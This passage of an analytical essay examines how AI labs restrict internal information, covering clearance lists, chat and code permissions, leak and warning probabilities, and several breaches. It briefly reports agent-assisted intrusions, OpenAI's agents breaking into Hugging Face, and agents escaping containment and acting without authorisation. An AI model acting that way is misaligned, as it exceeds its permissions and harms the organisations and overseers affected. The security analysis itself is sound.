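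A reporter confirmed part of this in person. Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* describes his walk through the restricted area at headquarters before an interview with Zuckerberg. He saw a couple of dozen researchers and whiteboards he couldn't decipher. Meta let a journalist into a space that employees needed special permission to enter, which makes it less likely that fear of the press was the main reason for the restriction. However, a guest on a brief visit can learn much less than an employee with months of access.

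Zuckerberg told Sources that he wanted to keep the lab's team as small as possible and fill it with researchers able to hold "the whole thing in their heads", which he thought few could do. His explanation did not mention secrecy. He wanted everyone on the team to understand the whole model, whereas Anthropic tried to limit how many people knew all its compute multipliers.

Meta hid the members' names from colleagues, which a preference for small teams doesn't explain. It may have wanted to make them harder for recruiters to find, since some of its expensive hires had already left for other labs by September 2025. It may also have wanted to avoid resentment, since existing employees were asking for raises after hearing what the newcomers earned. Both explanations are guesses.

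People seem to get access to TBD Lab's work mainly by joining the team, rather than by being added to a list. Hiring therefore largely determines who may know about the work, and Zuckerberg was personally involved in recruiting. This avoids many of the small approvals that a tent needs. It is less clear what happens when someone in another group, such as an infrastructure engineer, needs to know about a model that TBD Lab is training.

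### Safety staff and the end of a restriction

Of the four companies, only Conjecture has published rules that cover most of the questions an employee might have about her own access.

| Project or policy | Who decides on access | Safety staff included by default | Appeal against a refusal | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tents | Not public; designated approvers decide on stored material | Not public | Not public | Not public; permissions for sensitive resources expire unless renewed |
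| Anthropic's compute multipliers | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Conjecture's secret projects | Members and project leader, with the final word to the coordinator | No; only the coordinator is included automatically | No appeal from the coordinator's decision | No fixed date; all members and the coordinator must agree |
| Meta's TBD Lab | Not public; Zuckerberg helped choose the team | Not public | Not public | Not public |

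Conjecture's policy gave safety staff no automatic right to check a secret project they had no part in. The company wrote the policy because its safety researchers might discover ways to make models more capable while studying how to control them, so the people who knew a secret would often be safety researchers themselves.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board reviewed the results of o1's safety evaluations and the criteria the company had used to decide whether the model was fit for launch. Committee members could have done so without being on the list during development. When OpenAI's own safety researchers were added to the list, and whether any of them had to ask, is not public.

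Amodei's phrase "those who need to know" leaves the same question open at Anthropic. The company's interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, which he compared in the interview to taking an X-ray. They would probably need to know about a compute multiplier that changed the model's architecture. A colleague who tests only the model's answers could do much of her work without knowing about it. Whether she needs to know depends on how someone else defines her task, and a strict approver might refuse her access.

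Little is also publicly known about when restrictions end. A product launch reveals that the model exists, but a lab can keep the training method secret for years afterwards. OpenAI's expiring permissions deal with the more ordinary problem of employees who move to another team and keep their access because nobody remembers to remove it. When a permission expires, somebody has to decide again whether the employee still needs the files.

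Someone removed from a project's clearance list still remembers what she has read. Conjecture's rules account for this when a project becomes secret after people have already heard about it. Anyone who then stops working on the project goes onto a separate list of people who still know about it.

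## Restricting code, documents and chat channels

Only a few of a lab's projects have clearance lists. Default permissions mostly determine what employees can find out about the rest. These settings control who can open a new chat channel, document or code repository if nobody changes them. If the default is open, employees can look at a colleague's work unless someone has restricted it, but if it is closed, they have to ask for access.

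Between 2023 and 2026 outsiders got into internal systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of using an internal AI tool to prepare to bug a conference room. None of these incidents was a press leak, but Anthropic had a damaging one in March 2026, when a memo by its chief executive reached a journalist.

### How the settings work

On Slack, the messaging service that both companies use, a channel is either open or invitation-only. Any employee can join an open channel and read its history, including discussions from before they were hired. Staff who haven't been invited to a private channel can't search its messages and usually can't see that it exists. A company can also divide Slack into workspaces with different permissions, as Calvin French-Owen saw at OpenAI, though he didn't describe who could enter which workspace.

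Programmers keep code in repositories, which also record every past change. On GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its monorepo, permission to read covers a whole repository. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that a company can require certain people to approve a change to a file, but it can't hide one folder from someone who can read the others. A lab that wants to keep a training method from most of its engineers therefore has to move the method into a separate repository. This slows down engineers whose code depends on the method, since they can no longer look up how it works or fix it themselves.

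Company-wide search leads people to documents they wouldn't otherwise have found, even though it normally returns only what they already had permission to open. A document that 3,000 people may open is fairly private as long as none of them knows where it is, but it stops being private once a search for its subject brings it up.

Access can also expire, as OpenAI's permissions for sensitive resources do. GitHub can give a program a token, or temporary key, that stops working after an hour. The time limit makes old stolen tokens useless, but it does little to stop a program that can copy thousands of files within an hour.

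### OpenAI's monorepo and its research notes

Some OpenAI employees were already complaining about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to the five people who spoke to Reuters for its November 2026 investigation in The Indian Express. The employees took their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away believing management was more interested in keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

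Two of the complaints were about default permissions. One was that the monorepo exposed sensitive projects to engineers who did not work on them. The other was that OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where employees feared a determined intruder could find the important parts.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models. This narrows the complaint but doesn't contradict it. OpenAI didn't say that all of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories, or when it set them up. The five people may also have been describing the company some years earlier. An engineer browsing the monorepo could perhaps learn that a project existed and roughly how it worked, but not enough to reproduce the model.

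One of the five and OpenAI itself said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work. Neither gave a date or a reason. The employees who had asked for tighter controls were worried about outsiders, especially foreign governments. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Closing research notes to most staff also reduces the number of people who could pass them to a reporter, but the Reuters account does not connect the restrictions to the press.

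Other weaknesses had little to do with read access. Employees often modified internal tools, such as the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security, according to one person. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned that April, thought that competition left AI leaders unable to "sacrifice velocity for security". Access restrictions are a good example of this conflict, because each new one makes some engineer wait for permission.

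### One intruder, every open channel

The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI shows the risk of open channels. According to Reuters, the hacker took details about GPT-4, then the company's most advanced model. If he reached only company-wide Slack channels, as OpenAI says, an intruder using any employee's account could have found the same details.

Employees drew a similar conclusion at the time. According to GZERO Media, they worried that if a private individual could get in, so could China. Aschenbrenner shared his memo with some board members later that year.

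An invitation-only channel would have limited the damage unless the hacker got into a member's account. It would also have excluded employees who had something to contribute to the discussion.

### Why AI agents change the risk

An AI agent is a model that can carry out a task over many steps, such as searching files and running programs, with little supervision. When an employee connects one to her work accounts, it can usually read everything she can open through them. Suppose she has permission to open half a million files but has looked at a few hundred. The rest were protected mainly because she lacked the time and interest to read them, and those limits don't apply to an agent.

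The size and complexity of OpenAI's monorepo may have deterred intruders, Reuters reported, but agents can now sort through that much material. Erik Avakian, a security adviser and former official whom Plumb interviewed, advises companies to start with the credential an agent uses rather than the agent itself. He tells them to find out which repositories the credential can read, which it can change, and whether it also gives access to other systems. He recommends giving each agent its own identity with only the permissions it needs, because an agent that uses an employee's credential also inherits permissions the employee no longer needs.

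Restricting what agents can read makes them less useful. An agent with access to the whole monorepo can trace how a change in one project will affect another, while one that can read only a single folder may break code elsewhere. Separate repositories therefore hinder a lab's work more than they did when only people read code.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI firm Hugging Face. In a post written after the break-in, *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman warned that AI was making forgotten permissions easier to find and exploit. OpenAI uses its own models to look for accounts with more access than they need, so that it can close the gaps before an attacker finds them. That should help with permissions nobody uses. It is harder to decide whether an engineer needs a repository she opens twice a year, because a model would have to know a lot about her job.

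### Hacktron's entry in July 2026

Three researchers at the security company Hacktron showed how much one employee's connected accounts could expose. According to *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, they took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. One of the employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's repositories. The researchers used it to open a harmless pull request (a proposed code change) in the monorepo, numbered 1,186,742, a sign of how heavily OpenAI uses that repository.

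They had needed less than 72 hours from the first discovery. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its side about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500. It told Reuters it had thanked them and taken steps against similar attacks, so the entry itself is not in dispute.

It is less certain what else rootxharsh and colleagues could have read. They viewed only a pull request, which they chose because it proved they had access without showing them anything sensitive. They wrote that Slack and email were also within reach in theory, because employees can connect those services to ChatGPT and Codex. They didn't test whether these employees had connected them, or whether the accounts could open any of the separate repositories where OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work. If the accounts couldn't open them, the separation would have worked as OpenAI intended.

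### The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan

Employees can look for sensitive information with tools they are already allowed to use. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer arrested in October 2026 over a recorder hidden in an OpenAI conference room, had joined the company in July 2025 and reportedly worked on its product team. Prosecutors say he used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. He allegedly also asked a productivity tool where the company's leaders met and where they received outside partners, according to the L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that he used an AI productivity agent for about a month, ending on 16 September.

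CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports prosecutors' claim that the engineer installed a recorder on 28 September, in a room where executives met government officials around that time. OpenAI's security team found it two days later, plugged into the back of a television.

He is accused of using a device to intercept conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison, and the searches are part of the evidence. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. His lawyer says he will contest the story that has formed around the case and calls the allegations "wholly out of character". OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card and has seen no sign that he took or improperly opened its code, customer data or model weights, the L.A. Times reported. In December 2026 prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke his $1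 million bond because they considered him a flight risk, while his lawyer said he had complied with every condition of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

If the claims about his searches are true, they expose a gap in how labs usually think about need-to-know. Room bookings and travel plans aren't technical secrets, so a lab may see little reason to hide them from employees. Each document reveals very little on its own, but an AI tool can combine a travel schedule, a list of attendees and a floor plan into an answer that may be more sensitive than any of them. Permissions apply to individual documents, so they don't easily prevent this.

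It is unclear whether the tool showed Alfozan anything he couldn't have opened himself. If it did, the fault was in the tool; otherwise, OpenAI would have to restrict the documents. According to prosecutors, the room was already off limits to him because only executives and their assistants could book it.

The searches left a record for investigators, which asking colleagues in person would not have done. Companies can use the same kind of record to look for an employee who talks to reporters.

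### Anthropic's open notebooks

Anthropic gives every employee a personal Slack channel called a "notebook", which colleagues can read, its head of growth said on the podcast Lenny's. The South Korean site Digital Today relayed the remarks from a Business Insider report of 6 April 2026. Employees, including Dario Amodei, use their notebooks much like a social media feed, posting what they are working on and thinking about. The head of growth said people could also read notebooks in the research organisation and learn whatever they wanted.

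That last claim is probably too generous. Anthropic had a need-to-know rule for its compute multipliers in 2023, and nothing suggests that researchers now post them where the sales staff can read them. More likely, Anthropic leaves opinions and work in progress open but restricts certain techniques. Researchers have to make that distinction themselves each time they write a post, though, and they can easily reveal part of a technique while describing a problem with it.

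Employees can use their notebooks to disagree. After one all-hands, an employee wrote in his notebook that Amodei had put something in a way that wasn't good, and a debate followed. The head of growth says he encourages colleagues to "argue with Dario". Other employees could see the employee's objection, add to it and see whether Amodei answered, which is nearly the opposite of Meta's hidden question ranking.

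One successful example from an executive on a podcast doesn't show how often this happens, or whether junior staff feel equally free. An objection on Slack also stays there under the employee's name. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's bluntness with the "radical transparency" that Ray Dalio introduced at the investment firm Bridgewater, whose critics argued that unrestrained candour can make employees more guarded. Still, employees who wouldn't dare start an argument can read one on Slack, which they couldn't do if it took place in an executive's private messages.

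### The memo that leaked in March 2026

Amodei's openness with his staff caused problems during a dispute with the American military over how it could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic objected to their use for surveillance and won considerable public sympathy. Albergotti cites people involved who said the White House was working on a way to calm the dispute.

On 4 March The Information obtained the memo in which Amodei disparaged OpenAI and described President Trump as a petty dictator. People familiar with the administration's reaction told Albergotti that officials were furious and that the memo encouraged them to carry out a threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could have done the company serious financial harm. Amodei apologized the next day and said the memo didn't reflect his "careful or considered views".

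Albergotti is probably right that the leak made a settlement harder, because the memo added a personal insult to a policy disagreement just when officials were looking for a way out of the dispute. But the leak may not have decided the outcome, since the administration had already made its threat and Amodei's opposition to the Pentagon was already public.

Albergotti thought the episode might make Amodei a more calculating chief executive. It is unclear whether Anthropic also changed who could read his writing. The notebooks may have remained open, since the description of them appeared a month after the leak and in the present tense. But Digital Today doesn't say when the podcast recorded the interview, and it may have been before the leak.

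RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* ("They broke through the defences in 12 hours") reports that a developer resigned publicly in September 2026 and said Anthropic was taking unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary workplace messaging services such as Slack. So Anthropic apparently hadn't moved all of its sensitive discussion elsewhere by then, though it may still have closed particular channels or shortened the list of people who receive the chief executive's memos.

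Amodei intended his memo for employees, and presumably at least one of them, or someone they showed it to, gave it to a journalist. Closing channels would therefore not have been an obvious remedy. To prevent the leak, he would have had to leave out the insults or send the memo to fewer people.

### Cathedral Systems and Anthropic's Slack

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's internal systems while taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. After its researchers had spent several days failing to get in directly, they used AI agents, which found a way in through business software Anthropic had bought from other companies in less than 12 hours. The researchers reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and Slack messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Reuters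 reported that employees discussed sensitive details of models in some of the Slack channels.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not accessed source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

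The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, according to Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both have money at stake, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the American government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI start-up Cognition, examined the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have handled its outside software suppliers better.

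Anthropic's assurance about code and weights leaves open what Cathedral could have learned from Slack, because some technical secrets are short enough to fit in a message. In the replies these outlets published, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the messages contained technical secrets.

The route Cathedral took also shows that an invitation-only channel may be open to more than its members. A channel with twelve members may also be readable by an application that the company connected to Slack for administrative purposes. Stamos described such connections as an acute problem for the whole industry. Working out who can read a channel therefore means counting the applications with access to it and the people who can get into those applications, including staff at the suppliers. Transcription software raises a similar problem because it turns a conversation that a few people heard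 into a file that others may be able to search.

Anthropic could respond by moving technical discussion to a more restricted system and giving fewer applications access to Slack, while leaving the notebooks open for arguments with Amodei. Researchers would then have to decide, several times a day, whether a thought was technical enough for the restricted system. If they usually chose the restricted system to be safe, colleagues would gradually see less of their work in the notebooks.

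## How much secrecy a smaller informed group buys

Clearance lists, invitation-only channels and separate repositories all shrink the informed group, the people with access to a given piece of internal information. Amodei has warned that a company where a thousand people know every secret is sure to have a leaker, which explains the appeal of a smaller group. Simple probability shows roughly how much secrecy a lab can gain this way, and when it gains very little.

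### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose *n* people know a secret, and each has the same probability *p* of leaking it within a year, whatever the others do. One person keeps quiet with probability 1 − p. The chance that everyone keeps quiet is that number multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a year (p = 0.001), a group of 30 has about a 3% chance of at least one leak, a group of 300 about 26%, and a group of 3,000 about 95%. The value of p is illustrative, so none of these percentages is an estimate for any lab.

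Halving a group of 30 roughly halves the yearly risk of a leak, to 1.5%, but halving a group of 3,000 only lowers it from 95% to 78%. A lab that halved the larger group would withhold the information from 1,500 employees and would probably still have a leak. It could expect 1.5 leaks a year instead of three, but the first leak of a secret usually does most of the damage.

The chance of a leak also grows with time, reaching about 14% over five years for the same group of 30. Keeping the group small therefore protects a launch date much better than it protects a training method that will be valuable for years.

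### Where the assumptions fail

People differ in how likely they are to leak. If 29 members of a group of 30 each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and the last has a 50% chance, the risk of a leak is 51%, compared with 3% if all 30 had a 0.1% chance. Removing that one person would reduce the risk more than removing the other 29, but a lab rarely knows who that person is.

The leaker may also be someone the lab can't remove from the access list. DT Next reported that Altman has announced plans on social media before his own staff knew about them. Those posts weren't leaks, since a chief executive can authorise his own disclosures, but they show that a shorter access list doesn't stop the people at the top from disclosing plans. An executive who wanted to influence a negotiation by talking anonymously to a journalist would be on nearly every list.

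Employees also influence one another's decisions to leak, and they often have the same grievances. Suppose nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a scandal gives everyone a 1% chance of leaking. The average p is still 0.001, but group size affects the chance of a leak very differently.

| People informed | Yearly risk if leaks are independent | Average yearly risk if leaks happen only in the bad year |
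|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 26% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 10% |

Cutting the informed group from 3,000 people to 300 helps a lot if people leak independently of one another, but barely helps if leaks come only from a shared grievance. In that case, the lab would do better to address the grievance, because 300 angry people are nearly certain to include a leaker.

Altman's company-wide meeting of September 2026 seems closer to the second pattern. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a copy of Bloomberg's report, attributes the account to "multiple people". In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development. In the week of the meeting, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Many of Altman's listeners probably cared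 about the same issue at the same time. But having several sources doesn't prove that several people independently decided to leak, since reporters routinely ask a second person to confirm what the first told them.

Secrecy can also provoke leaks. If a lab cuts a group from 3,000 to 300 and the remaining members become twice as likely to leak, the risk of a leak is 45% instead of 26%. If they become ten times as likely, the risk returns to 95%. Employees who lose access can't leak the secret itself, but they can tell a reporter that it exists. It is unknown how often this happens at AI labs. Somebody at Meta leaked the memo that threatened leakers with dismissal, so the threat didn't deter that person, but it may not have caused the leak.

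### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used much the same formula to test whether large conspiracies could stay secret, aiming to show how implausible some popular beliefs are. For example, he calculated that if NASA had faked the moon landings with the knowledge of its 411,000 staff, there was a 95% chance that somebody would have exposed the hoax within 3.7 years.

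Grimes treated 1 − (1 − p)^n as a yearly rate of exposure, φ, and calculated the chance of exposure within *t* years as 1 − e^(−φt). This gives nearly the same answer as the simple formula for small groups, but a lower one for large groups, because φ can never exceed one. With p at 0.001 and 3,000 people, Grimes's formula gives a 61% chance of exposure in the first year, while the simple formula gives 95%. However many people are involved, his formula takes at least three years to reach 95%, which is why his estimates for the largest supposed conspiracies all fall between about three and four years.

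Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests.

| Exposed secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
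| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He also counted far more people than probably knew, using the agency's entire staff for PRISM. Both choices lower p, and he made them to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

The estimates of p differ too much to give a lab much guidance. To keep the risk below 5% for five years, a lab could inform about 2,500 people using the lowest value, from PRISM, but only about 40 using the FBI value. The illustrative p of 0.001 is four times the FBI value and more than 200 times the PRISM value.

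Grimes acknowledged that his estimate of p might be too high because he used only exposed secrets, but he thought his generous head counts more than made up for this. He also noted that p must vary with how committed people are, and that he had not modelled their motives or their effect on one another. One disclosure isn't always enough to expose a secret. In one of his examples, an FBI scientist wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the tests, and they ignored him for years.

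The comparison with AI labs is loose. All three secrets concealed serious wrongdoing, which gives people a moral reason to speak, whereas most of a lab's secrets are ordinary commercial ones. If employees leaked at the PRISM rate, a company of 3,000 would leak a given secret about once every 80 years. But Bloomberg published Altman's remarks the same week he made them, so the leak rate p for remarks at staff meetings must be far higher than any Grimes estimated.

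His original formula also wrongly allowed the chance that a secret had come out to fall over time when a group shrinks. For 5,000 conspirators whose number halved every ten years, the chance peaked at 12% after 14 years and then declined, even though an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced it with a formula that adds up the risk over the whole period, so the total can only rise. His conclusions about groups of constant size did not change. His later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected formula.

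A lab that shortens an existing clearance list can't undo the risk it has already run, so the formula should count everyone who has ever known the secret, including former employees.

### Finding the leaker

A shorter list also makes a leaker easier to identify. If only twelve people could open a document, investigators can question all of them in a day or two, which is hardly possible with 3,000. Employees who realise this may decide not to leak, which would reduce p as well as n. In the example above, cutting the group from 3,000 to 300 lowers the yearly risk to 26%. If fear of discovery also halves p, the risk falls to 14%.

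The special version of ChatGPT that OpenAI reportedly uses to investigate leaks relies on this principle. When an article contains several internal details, investigators can look for people who had access to all of them. Suppose the details came from three documents, each open to a randomly chosen tenth of a 3,000-person company. Only about three people could have opened all three. In practice the list of suspects would be much longer, because colleagues on the same project can usually open the same files. The method can also fail when a reporter combines details from several sources, because the only person with access to every detail may be innocent.

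The Decoder suggests that the system may draw on an internal AI agent that OpenAI's engineers had recently presented. The agent lets employees search company knowledge in Slack and Google Docs. The report relies on one unnamed source, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The system may deter leaks as long as employees believe it works. But it evidently didn't deter everyone, because somebody told The Information about it.

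Access records show only who could have opened a leaked file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, describes two techniques for narrowing down who leaked it. A lab can put a unique marker in each person's or team's copy of a document. It can also plant a "canary trap", a slightly altered version of a training recipe or a set of parameters, and watch for the altered detail to appear elsewhere.

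A leaker who describes a document over the telephone doesn't pass on the marker, but may well repeat the false detail. A colleague with a legitimate need may also rely on that detail, so the lab has to choose something harmless. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place both techniques at the fourth of their five security levels, the one designed to stop most operations by foreign intelligence agencies. A lab could also use them against press leaks, though they would be of little use after an all-hands, where thousands of people hear the same words.

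The smaller group that speeds up identification also puts more suspicion on people who did nothing wrong. If one of twelve people leaked, the other eleven are serious suspects, whereas in a group of 3,000 hardly anyone would have suspected them. A company may also identify the wrong person. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed after the Astra leak all deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

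### Whether leaks fell

Leaks continued after Meta and OpenAI introduced restrictions. At Meta, audio of Zuckerberg speaking to staff was still reaching the public in July 2026, about a year and a half after the company changed its all-hands meetings.

OpenAI announced more internal segmentation in September 2024 and tightened its security in 2025. Reporters have since obtained accounts of several staff meetings and announcements. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Pivoting to a Focus on Business and Productivity Only*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the head of applications, Fidji Simo, warned staff at an all-hands against letting "side quests" distract the company. Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* describes another all-hands at which employees questioned Altman intensely about a deal with the American military. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities,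 Preps 'Spud' AI Model* that Altman had told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams and that OpenAI had finished the initial development of a model code-named Spud.

These leaks don't show that OpenAI's tents failed, because executives made the remarks to large audiences and a tent protects only information restricted to its members. A fairer test would be to count the technical details that leaked from projects with a clearance list. The Information's report on Astra's design may be an example, but the number of people who had access to that design is not public.

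Employees have also disclosed safety findings. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an employee told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The remark was too vague to match to a particular document, and anyone who had heard of the incidents could have made it. Even so, it was specific enough for Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) to quote it in a letter that September and ask OpenAI for a list and description of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation.

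No public count shows how often either company leaked before and after its restrictions, let alone how often it would have leaked without them. Published stories are a poor substitute, partly because OpenAI became far more newsworthy over the same period, which gave reporters more reason to pursue its employees. Counting stories also ignores workforce growth. If a company doubles its staff and the number of leaks stays the same, leaks per employee have halved. The restrictions may therefore have prevented many leaks or hardly any.

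### Weights and technical secrets

Without such a count, the case for a restriction depends on how much harm a leak would do and how many people need the information. By that standard, the case is strongest for model weights. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work, because an attacker who obtains them can abuse the model with almost no restraint. A RAND newsletter listed steps labs could take right away, including reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights. It also recommended programs against insider threats and exercises in which outsiders imitate likely attackers.

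Few employees need to copy the weights, so a lab can keep the group able to do so very small without much disrupting everyone else's work. In a group that small, removing people also lowers the risk roughly in proportion to the number removed.

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's work from model weights to technical secrets, which they call algorithmic insights. They drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. Compartmentalization is the central principle of their advice. They wrote that the risk of theft or leakage generally rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with an insight. They saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

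They illustrate the security levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how it affects another team's secret training recipe. In a lab without compartmentalization, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. At the second level, the head of the other team summarizes what she needs. At the third, someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that reveals none of its techniques, and software records the transfer. At the fifth and highest level, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers prepare her summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at an agreed place.

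Dr. Chen gets an answer at every level, but the number of people who know the full recipe falls sharply after the first level. This works better than refusing her access, provided that whoever writes the summary understands her question. If she later needs a detail the summary omits, she has to ask again, which could take a long time at the highest level.

The report provides expert judgement and a plausible mechanism, but it does not measure how many leaks or thefts compartmentalization prevents. The experts agreed that insights need to be compartmentalized and that personnel are a primary risk. They disagreed about whether the strictest measures justify the loss of productivity and collaboration. The framework covers disgruntled employees and attackers ranging from amateur hackers to foreign states, but the report did not study press leaks. It therefore supports restricting technical secrets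 mainly as a defence against theft.

### Remarks and strategy

The case for restricting leaders' remarks is weaker. A chief executive addresses the whole company to tell everyone something, and the more people he excludes, the less he achieves. Meta apparently invited more than 70,000 people to hear Zuckerberg speak in January 2025. If one in 10,000 of them had told a reporter what he said, there would have been about seven leaks, and halving the audience would still have left three or four.

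Most leaked remarks also do less lasting harm than a stolen model, though there are exceptions, such as Amodei's memo of March 2026. Unreleased financial figures can matter a great deal to a company preparing to sell shares. But usually only a small group needs the details of a negotiation or a set of accounts, so a lab can restrict those details and still discuss its general direction with everyone.

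Altman's remarks about slowing down were general, and telling fewer employees would have kept very little out of the news. According to Ghaffary and Metz, before Altman made the remarks, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a post calling on AI companies to coordinate slowdowns as needed.

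## Fewer informed staff, less debate and fewer warnings

Employees who know enough about confidential work to leak it may also be able to spot mistakes in it. When a lab shortens a clearance list or closes a repository, it can prevent warnings as well as leaks. How many warnings it loses depends on what the excluded employees would have understood and whether anyone would have listened to them.

### From problem to correction

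Suppose a lab is testing a model on a computer that should have no connection to the internet, and the model finds one. For an employee's warning to lead to a fix, five things usually have to happen. Somebody sees the log of the computer's connections. She recognizes that one entry is abnormal. She discusses her worry with a colleague or two, because most worries turn out to be nothing and few people want to bring a director a false alarm. She raises it with somebody who can stop the test. That person takes her seriously and acts.

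| Step | What compartmentalization does to it |
|---|---|
| Seeing the facts | Only the informed group can open the log |
| Understanding them | An employee may see the log without knowing how the test was designed or what the model can do |
| Testing the worry with colleagues | She can discuss it only with cleared people, who may not include the best expert |
| Raising it | Her usual manager may not be cleared, and in a small group she is easy to identify |
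| Being heard | Executives may hear one voice instead of ten, but they can ignore ten as well |

The loss at the third step is easy to overlook because it leaves no record. In an open channel, an engineer puzzled by a result can post a question and get an answer from someone she has never met. Inside a tent, she first has to find out who is cleared, and if none of them knows the answer, she has to get an expert added or drop the question. Most small doubts aren't worth that much trouble, so people presumably drop many of them, including a few that would have mattered.

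At the fourth step, the short list of people with access helps investigators find a leaker, but it also helps a manager guess who complained. An employee can hardly stay anonymous when she raises a concern about something that only twelve people know. If she has just seen colleagues lose their jobs after a leak investigation, as OpenAI's staff did in 2026, she may think hard about the risk of being identified.

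### The chance of at least one warning

Let *q* be the probability that one informed person notices a given problem and raises it, which covers the first four steps. If *n* people are informed and each acts independently, the leak formula also gives the chance of at least one warning, with q in place of p:

1 − (1 − q)^n

This time the lab wants a high result.

With an illustrative q of 0.01, a group of 300 has about a 95% chance of producing a warning. Cutting the group to 30 lowers the chance to about 26%. Now suppose that 5 of the 30 are safety reviewers, who look for problems of this kind, and that each has a q of 0.2.

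| Informed group | Chance of at least one warning |
|---|---|
| 300 ordinary members | 95% |
| 30 ordinary members | 26% |
| 25 ordinary members and 5 reviewers | 75% |
| 17 ordinary members and 13 reviewers | 95% |

The five reviewers alone would give a 67% chance of a warning, so the other 25 people add fairly little. Who is in the group can matter more than how many people are in it. Replacing five ordinary members with five reviewers nearly triples the chance of a warning. The group still has 30 members, so the risk of a leak stays the same unless reviewers leak more than other people do.

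Nobody has measured q at an AI lab, and it must vary widely from one problem to the next. A reviewer who is very good at finding dangerous answers from a model may be unable to find a badly configured server that a network engineer would notice quickly. A need-to-know rule tends to exclude that engineer because no particular task on the project requires her. A lab that relies on reviewers therefore has to guess what sort of problem it will have.

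People also miss the same things. Suppose that in half of all cases everyone has come to see the warning sign as normal, so nobody raises it, and in the other half each person has a q of 0.02. The average q is still 0.01, but the group of 300 now has a 50% chance of producing a warning, and the group of 30 has a 23% chance. If shared blind spots are the main problem, a lab loses less by keeping the group small and gains more from adding one newcomer who doesn't share them.

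Discussion also breaks the assumption of independence, but usually in the lab's favour. When one engineer asks about an odd result, the question prompts several others to look at it.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

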